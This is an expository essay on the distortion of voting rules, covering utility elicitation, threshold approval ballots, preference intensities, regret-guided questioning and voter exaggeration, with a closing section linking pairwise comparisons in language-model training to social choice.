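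The bounds also depend on the spatial model being right. *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* shows that Plurality Veto can do badly on the unit-sum scale, where its distortion can grow with the number of voters. It may elect a compromise that a few voters rank first and everyone else ranks second, although those other voters might get no utility from it. The harmonic lottery has unbounded metric distortion, because it sometimes picks an alternative uniformly at random, and that alternative could be very far from everyone. It can be hard to know which model fits. People choosing a library site may care about whether it is on their way to work, and then how well a site suits them doesn't depend on distance alone. The paper constructs rules whose distortion is within a constant or logarithmic factor of the best possible in both models.

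### How much weight should a worst case have?

Distortion is high only when the supporters of the chosen alternative barely care and its opponents care a great deal. If strength of preference is unrelated to which side people are on, this is rare in large groups. Delemazure, Lang and Pierczyński (2024), in *Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives under the Lens of Pairwise Distortion*, simulated majority votes between two alternatives with several distributions of utilities, one of which came from people's ratings of bars. The worst-case ratio is 3, but the average ratio was highest with two voters, at about 1.11, and approached 1 as the number of voters grew.

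Judging rules by their worst cases can also favour rules that usually do worse. On the unit-sum scale, plurality voting has the best possible order of distortion for a rule that doesn't use chance, while the Borda count has unbounded distortion. In the example with six voters, for instance, the Borda count elects b, everyone's second choice, whose total utility might be zero. But if each voter's utilities are evenly spaced, b has a third more total utility than a or d. Delemazure and colleagues find that the Borda count generally does much better than plurality on average.

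However, these averages depend on the assumed distributions. Strength of preference is often related to which side people are on, as in the earlier road example, and a simulation that draws everyone's utilities from the same symmetric distribution would almost never produce such a case. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) takes an intermediate approach, averaging over random variation in how voters rank the alternatives but still considering the worst distribution of utilities.

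A low distortion is useful even if the worst case is rare. If we accept the unit-sum scale, choosing x in the ten-voter example loses at most 27% of the attainable welfare. A high distortion is weaker evidence, because it shows only that a large loss is possible.

A more serious problem is that distortion depends on the scale. The table shows x's distortion in the ten-voter example under different assumptions.

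| Assumption | Distortion of x |
|---|---|
| Utilities run from 0 for the worst alternative to 1 for the best | 1 |
| The best alternative has utility 1 and the others are between 0 and 1 | 9/8 |
| Costs are distances | 11/9 |
| Utilities add up to 1 | 11/8 |
| No common scale | unbounded |

The voters and their rankings are the same in every row. The scale can also affect how quickly distortion grows with m. If each voter's favourite has utility 1, the plurality winner's sum is at least n/m, so its distortion is at most m instead of m². The harmonic lottery's distortion instead rises from roughly √m on the unit-sum scale to roughly m^(2/3), because a voter's second choice can now have a utility close to 1 and harmonic scores no longer limit the sums.

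The unit-sum scale, like the unit-range scale, gives voters equal weight regardless of how much they have at stake. The loss of actual welfare can therefore be much larger than the bound of 11/8 on the normalised sum.

### What a third alternative can reveal

Rankings may already contain some of the missing information about how strongly voters prefer one alternative to another. Delemazure and colleagues consider a choice between x and y by voters who also rank 100 other alternatives. Of every 100 voters, 51 rank x first and y second, while 49 rank y first and x last. A majority prefers x, but the 49 probably care more, since they put 100 alternatives between y and x while the 51 put none.

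On the unit-range scale, each of the 49 gains exactly 1 from y rather than x, and each of the 51 loses between 0 and 1. Choosing y can therefore lose at most 2 units of welfare, while choosing x could lose as much as 49. However, y is still not a guaranteed winner, because the 51 might all consider it almost worthless.

Arrow's independence condition requires a rule to ignore this information when comparing x with y. To measure how much welfare can be lost as a result, Delemazure and colleagues define pairwise distortion, which compares the welfare of the better of two alternatives with that of the one a rule ranks higher. Voters may also rank other alternatives, but the comparison covers only these two.

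In the earlier metric example, where majority voting has a distortion of 3, half the voters are at y and the other half are midway between x and y. If we add an alternative z at the midpoint, the voters there rank it first, and those at y rank it between y and x. The new rankings show that the voters who prefer x to y are close to the middle, so their preference is probably weak.

The Borda count becomes more reliable as more alternatives are spread evenly along the line from x to y. Its worst-case pairwise distortion with m alternatives is (m + 1)/(m − 1), which is 3 with two alternatives, 2 with three and 1.2 with eleven. Majority voting stays at 3 however many alternatives there are, because it depends on only two of them. A town choosing between two library sites could therefore ask residents to rank them along with imaginary sites in between, which would serve only as reference points.

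Badly placed alternatives make the Borda count less reliable than majority voting. Suppose nine alternatives are bunched together right next to x, and y is far away. Ten voters just beyond the bunch rank y last and x second to last, so each gives x only one more point than y, even though they are very close to x. One voter just past the midpoint ranks y first and x last, which gives y ten more points than x. x and y therefore tie under the Borda count, and if the tie goes to y, the voters' total distance from the winner is nearly 21 times what it would have been with x. The number of alternatives ranked between x and y is good evidence of how strongly a voter prefers one to the other only if those alternatives are spread out.

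In the simulations, the average pairwise distortion of the Borda count and Copeland's rule fell as the number of alternatives grew, although on a one-dimensional line the Borda count still did worse than majority voting. Ranking x and y by how many voters put each first did worse with more alternatives, because each ballot counted only towards the voter's favourite, which was less likely to be x or y.

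## What to ask voters when the evidence does not decide

Adding imaginary alternatives to a ballot is an indirect way to find out how strongly voters prefer one alternative to another. A group can also ask them directly, but answering takes time and effort, so it helps to know which questions are worth asking.

### Asking for a few utilities

The most direct question is how much utility a voter would get from a particular alternative. *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2019) studies how much a few such answers help when voters' complete rankings are already known. Utilities in its model can be any non-negative numbers, with no common range or total. But its methods add up answers from different voters, so all voters must answer in the same unit.

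Suppose everyone states the utility of their favourite, and the group picks the alternative whose supporters report the greatest total. The distortion is then at most m, the number of alternatives, whereas rankings without a common scale put no limit on it. If voters report the utilities of their top λ alternatives, the distortion is at most

1 + (m − 1)/λ.

To see why, let y be the chosen alternative and x the best one. The utilities that voters report for x add up to no more than those they report for y. A voter who ranks x outside their top λ values it no more than the average of the λ utilities they reported, so together these voters add to x's total at most 1/λ of everything they reported. They reported utilities only for the other m − 1 alternatives, none of which has a greater reported total than y, so they add at most (m − 1)/λ times y's reported total.

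In the ten-voter example, suppose x's eight supporters each value x at 1, while the voters who rank y and z first each value their favourite at 3. The reported totals are 8 for x and 3 each for y and z, but x is not yet a guaranteed winner, because its supporters might be almost indifferent between all three alternatives. Asking each supporter how much they value their second choice could settle the matter. If they all answer 0.5, each gains at least 0.5 from having x rather than either rival. Their combined gain is then at least 4, while the one voter who prefers that rival to x loses at most 3, so x is guaranteed to win.

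### Searching down a ranking

Asking only about the top few alternatives can miss a lot of utility when the list is long. Amanatidis and colleagues therefore search each voter's ranking. They first ask for the utility of the voter's favourite, v, and then look for the lowest-ranked alternative worth at least v/√m. They ask about an alternative in the middle of the list, and continue in the lower half if its utility is at least v/√m and in the upper half otherwise. Each answer halves the remaining list, so about log₂ m questions are enough.

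The method counts the favourite as v, every other alternative down to the cut-off as v/√m, and the rest as 0. It then picks the alternative with the greatest total. This understates the best alternative's sum in two ways:

- Voters who rank it above the cut-off may value it at up to √m times the amount counted. Their true utilities for it therefore add up to at most √m times the winner's total.
- Voters who rank it below the cut-off value it at less than v/√m each. The sum of everyone's v is at most m times the winner's total, because no alternative gets more than that from its own supporters. These voters therefore also add at most √m times the winner's total.

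With one cut-off, the distortion is at most 2√m, where m is the number of alternatives. With k cut-offs, it falls to order m^(1/(k+1)), and each voter answers on the order of k log m questions. With about log m cut-offs, and therefore on the order of log² m questions per voter, the distortion stays below a constant for any m.

These growth rates favor the search only when there are many alternatives. With 100 alternatives, the search takes up to 8 questions per voter and guarantees a distortion of at most 20, while asking for the utilities of each voter's top 8 guarantees at most about 13.4. With 10,000 alternatives, the search takes up to 15 questions per voter and guarantees at most 200, while asking about the top 15 guarantees at most about 668.

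Ebadian and Shah later showed in *Every Bit Helps* that far fewer questions can achieve the same growth rates of distortion. With any fixed number λ of questions per voter, their method has distortion of the best possible order, which is m^(1/λ), or n^(1/λ) if there are fewer voters than alternatives. Two questions per voter are therefore enough for distortion of order √m, which previously took about log m questions.

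Each voter first states the utility of their favourite alternative. The method then forms a committee of about √m alternatives and asks each voter for the utility of their favourite committee member. The committee must represent voters according to how much they have at stake. For any alternative outside the committee, the voters who prefer it to every member must account for at most c/√m of the total utility reported in the first round, where c is a constant.

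The proof divides the voters into those who prefer the best alternative to every committee member and those who don't. The first group has so little at stake that it adds at most c√m times the winner's total utility to the best alternative's total. Each voter in the second group likes some committee member at least as much as the best alternative, so the group adds no more than the utility in its second answers. Some member of the √m-member committee receives at least 1/√m of that utility, and the winner's total is at least as great as that member's share. The second group therefore adds at most √m times the winner's total.

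For voting, however, the committees that Ebadian and Shah use have a c of about 32. With 100 alternatives, this argument bounds the distortion at about 330, whereas asking voters for the utilities of their top two alternatives guarantees 50.5. The method is more practical for assigning n objects to n people, where Ebadian and Shah can always find a committee with c = 1. Two questions then guarantee a distortion of at most 2√n, or 20 for 100 people.

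Voters also have to answer in rounds, because each question depends on everyone's earlier answers. The number of questions per voter required for constant distortion is still unknown, but it is at least of order log m and at most of order log² m.

### Approval above a threshold

Voters usually find it easier to say whether one alternative is worth at least three times as much as another than to put a number on either. Amanatidis and colleagues show that asking on the order of log² m such questions also achieves constant distortion. But these answers only compare a voter's own utilities with each other, so the group must also assume a common scale, here the unit-sum scale.

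Another option is to ask voters which alternatives are worth more to them than a stated threshold. Latifian, Nilipour and Voudouris (2026) analyse such ballots in *The Distortion of Threshold Approval Multiwinner Voting*. In their model, each voter's utilities sum to one, all voters face the same thresholds, and voters don't submit rankings. The results apply to committees of any size, including a single winner.

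If each voter approves the alternatives they value at 1/(2m) or more, and the alternative with the most approvals wins, the distortion is at most 4m. The best alternative's total utility, W, is at least n/m, because that is the average over all alternatives. Voters who don't approve of it contribute less than n/(2m), which is at most W/2, so those who do approve contribute at least W/2. Each of them values it at no more than 1, so it has at least W/2 approvals. The winner has at least as many, each worth at least 1/(2m), so its total utility is at least W/(4m).

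A threshold above 1/(m − 1) gives no such protection. Every voter might place every alternative below it, and the group could then pick one that is worth almost nothing to anyone while all the others are worth nearly 1/(m − 1) to everyone.

Lotteries help here too. If the threshold is 1/√m and a coin toss decides between the approval winner and a random alternative, the distortion is at most 2√m. With several thresholds, voters sort the alternatives into bands by utility, and the rule assigns each alternative the lowest utility in its band. With about log₂ m thresholds, the distortion is at most 8, or at most 4 with a lottery.

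The table compares what different ballots can guarantee with 100 alternatives when the rule doesn't use chance.

| What each voter reports | Assumption about utilities | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | They add up to 1 | at least 2,451 |
| Ranking, and the utility of their favourite | Common unit | at most 100 |
| Ranking, and up to eight utilities found by searching | Common unit | at most 20 |
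| Ranking, and the utilities of their top eight | Common unit | at most 13.4 |
| Approvals above one threshold | They add up to 1 | at most 400 |
| Bands between seven thresholds | They add up to 1 | at most 4.3 |

The last ballot has the lowest bound, but it is hard to fill in because its lowest threshold is 1/200. Few people could say whether their sixtieth choice provides more or less than half a percent of their total utility from all the alternatives.

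A threshold too high to limit distortion by itself may still help establish a guaranteed winner. In the ten-voter example on the unit-sum scale, suppose each of x's eight supporters says that x is worth at least 0.6. The two rivals are then worth at most 0.4 together, so each supporter gains at least 0.2 from x over either rival. Their combined gain of at least 1.6 exceeds the one dissenter's maximum loss of 1, so x is a guaranteed winner. But 0.6 is above 1/(m − 1) = 0.5, so a group using this threshold without the rankings could choose a nearly worthless alternative.

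### Marking strong preferences

A ballot can also keep the ranking and let voters mark where their preference is strong. Two people might both rank pizza above steak and burgers, but if one of them is a vegetarian, a mark after pizza would show that person's stronger preference. Kahng, Latifian and Shah proposed these ballots in 2023 and studied them on the unit-sum scale. They introduced the price of ignoring intensities, which measures how much higher the distortion can be when a rule ignores the marks.

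Abbaszadeh, Ansarifar and colleagues, in *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities*, apply the idea to the spatial model, where voters want the winner to be as close to them as possible. A voter strongly prefers one alternative to the next on their ballot if the first is at most α times as far from them as the second, for a fixed α such as 1/2.

If voters must mark every strong preference, a missing mark shows that the next alternative is not much further away. The distortion can then fall below 3, the best guarantee possible from rankings alone. For instance, if α is 1/3 and every voter's first mark comes between their second and third choices, some rule guarantees a distortion of at most 7/3. If marks are voluntary, voters may not make any, so the best general guarantee is still 3.

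Even compulsory marks become less useful as the number of alternatives grows, because many weak preferences in a row can add up to a large difference in distance. With ten alternatives and α = 1/2, no rule can guarantee a distortion below about 2.88. In some elections, though, the marks help a lot. Abbaszadeh and colleagues construct two voters' rankings of ten alternatives for which any rule that ignores the marks may have a distortion of 3, while a rule that uses them can choose an alternative with a distortion of only about 1.06.

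Abramowitz, Anshelevich and Zhu (2019), in *Awareness of Voter Passion Greatly Improves the Distortion of Metric Social Choice*, calculate how much it helps to know the strength of voters' preferences when there are two candidates. They define this strength as a voter's distance to the less preferred candidate divided by the distance to the preferred one.

| What the group knows about each voter | Lowest possible distortion |
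|---|---|
| Which candidate they prefer | 3 |
| Also whether the strength is at least 1 + √2 (about 2.41) | 1.83 |
| The exact strength | √2 (about 1.41) |

One extra yes-or-no answer per voter therefore provides most of the benefit. With a cut-off of 2 instead of 2.41, the group can guarantee a distortion of 2 even without learning which candidate the less passionate voters prefer.

Knowing the exact strength of each voter's preference doesn't bring the distortion down to 1, because strength is a ratio of distances and the distances themselves remain unknown. Suppose two possible library sites, x and y, are 1 km apart on a straight road. Ann lives between them, 1/3 km from x and 2/3 km from y. Bob lives beyond y, 1 km from y and 2 km from x. Ann prefers x and Bob prefers y, both with strength 2. The total distance is 7/3 km for x and 5/3 km for y, so y is better. But if Ann lived 1 km beyond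 x and Bob lived between the sites, 1/3 km from y, their preferences and strengths would be the same and x would be better. The strengths therefore don't guarantee that either site has the lower total distance.

Knowing the strengths of voters' preferences can establish a guaranteed winner if enough voters agree. When the sites are 1 km apart, the triangle inequality implies that a voter with a strength of 2 saves between 1/3 km and 1 km if their preferred site is chosen. If ten voters all have a strength of 2 and nine prefer x, choosing x saves those nine at least 3 km in total, while the tenth loses at most 1 km.

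### Choosing questions by maximum regret

A group can save effort by asking only questions whose answers could affect its choice. Lu and Boutilier find these questions using maximum regret, the most welfare a choice could lose. Their method starts with the alternative whose maximum regret is lowest and the rival that could beat it by the most. It then looks for the voter and question that, given a favourable answer, would most reduce the rival's greatest possible lead. It recalculates after each answer and stops when the maximum regret reaches 0 or is low enough for the group.

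In the ten-voter example on the unit-sum scale, x has a maximum regret of 1 and does worst when a dissenter values their favorite much more than x, so it makes sense to question the dissenters first. Suppose y's supporter says that y is worth at most 0.1 more to them than x, and z's supporter says the same about z. The maximum regret of x falls to 0.1. The group can then ask one of x's supporters whether x is worth at least 0.6 to them. If it is, that voter gains at least 0.2 from x over either rival, and x is a guaranteed winner after three questions. If the dissenters' preferences are stronger than this, the group will have to question more of x's supporters.

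Lu and Boutilier tested their method on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi and on 3,662 ballots that ranked all twelve candidates in Dublin North in the 2002 Irish election. The table shows how many questions per voter it took to bring the maximum regret to 0. One of the rival methods selects the questions that reveal the most about the rankings, whether or not they are relevant to the choice of winner.

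| Data and type of question | Guided by regret | Most revealing | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi: which of these two do you prefer? | 11.8 | 20.6 | 20.6 |
| Sushi: what is your next favourite? | 3.4 | 4.2 | 5.5 |
| Dublin: which of these two do you prefer? | 18.6 | 31.8 | 31.2 |
| Dublin: who is your next favourite? | 5.5 | 6.9 | 8.4 |

Stopping early saves even more comparisons. In the Dublin data, 5.8 comparisons per voter reduced the maximum regret to 18% of its initial value, whereas the other methods needed at least 24 to do the same.

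These figures don't show how quickly a group could find the alternative with the greatest total utility, because Lu and Boutilier measured regret in Borda points. Complete rankings determine every Borda score, so the maximum regret must reach 0 by the time voters have ranked everything. If regret is measured in actual utilities, the maximum may still be large after voters have ranked everything, and the group then has to ask them the harder questions about strength of preference.

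### Exaggeration, mistakes and different scales

All these methods rely on voters' answers, and voters who know how the group will use their answers may exaggerate. Suppose the group asks voters only for the utility of their favourite. If x's eight supporters each report 1, y's one supporter can make y win by reporting 9. Voters can also manipulate questioning guided by regret, because a dissenter can help x win by understating their loss and may be able to stop x from winning by overstating it.

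A fixed scale limits the damage from false claims. In the threshold example, x remains a guaranteed winner even if the dissenter claims the largest possible loss, because the calculation already allows for it. But if x's supporters falsely claimed that x is worth at least 0.6 to them, the guarantee would no longer hold.

Abramowitz and colleagues assume that voters are truthful, and argue that this is often more reasonable for strengths of preference than for rankings. Groups can observe strength passively, for example from how quickly people answer a survey, or from actions that take time or money, such as volunteering or donating. A committee member who argues passionately for a proposal also puts their reputation at stake. These sacrifices and risks discourage exaggeration, but they don't make the signals comparable between voters, since a large donation may show only that the donor is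 rich.

Honest mistakes do less harm if they are limited. If every reported utility is between half and twice the true one, the alternative with the greatest reported total has a true total at least a quarter as large as the greatest true total. Amanatidis and colleagues note that errors of this kind only worsen the constants in their bounds.

Filos-Ratsikas, Kalantzis and Voudouris (2025), in *Utilitarian Distortion with Predictions*, consider what to do when the rankings are correct but the reported utilities might be completely wrong. Suppose 100 voters form ten equal groups, each with a different favourite, and everybody ranks an eleventh alternative, o, second. All voters report a utility of ½ for their favourite and ½ for o, giving o a total of 50 and each favourite a total of 5. If the reports are false and people get utility only from their favourites, o's total is 0. To limit distortion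 in that case, the voters must choose one of the favourites, which gives only a tenth of o's total utility if the reports are true.

More generally, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues prove that the best possible trade-off for rules that don't use chance is a distortion of order λm when the reports are accurate and m³/λ when they are not, for any λ from 1 to m. Setting λ = m gives order m² in both cases, the same as rankings alone. A group willing to use chance can toss a coin to choose between the alternative with the greatest reported total and the one selected by the best method based on rankings. Its expected welfare is then at least half of the greatest possible if the reports are accurate, and at least half of what the rankings alone would guarantee if they are not.

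Voters may also answer sincerely but use the scale differently, as participants did in the French voting experiment. The earlier test for uncertain weights then applies, where k is the largest number of another voter's units that one voter's reported unit can be worth. In the example where x's supporters gain at least 4 and the dissenter loses at most 3, x is guaranteed to win only if k is below 4/3. Asking for more precise answers on the same scales would not reduce k, but it might show that x's lead is large enough to guarantee a win anyway.

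### Comparisons used to train language models

Developers of language models often ask people which of two responses to a prompt is better, and train a scoring function to predict the answers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey, explains that with unlimited data and no restrictions on the scores, the standard method ranks responses by a version of the Borda count. These comparisons generally can't identify the response with the greatest total utility, because populations with different totals can produce the same percentages of votes. One comparison per person also can't distinguish a population indifferent between two responses from one split evenly between people with strong opposing preferences.

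Two comparisons per person can reveal much more than one, because they show which preferences tend to go together. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons each are enough to identify how common each type of person is, if people's utilities are weighted sums of known features of the responses and some mild further conditions hold. A developer could then maximise total utility or another measure of welfare. In the version of the model where people sometimes choose the response they like less, a given difference in utility makes everyone equally likely to do so. This assumption provides the common unit, much as the smallest noticeable improvement does in Edgeworth's proposal.
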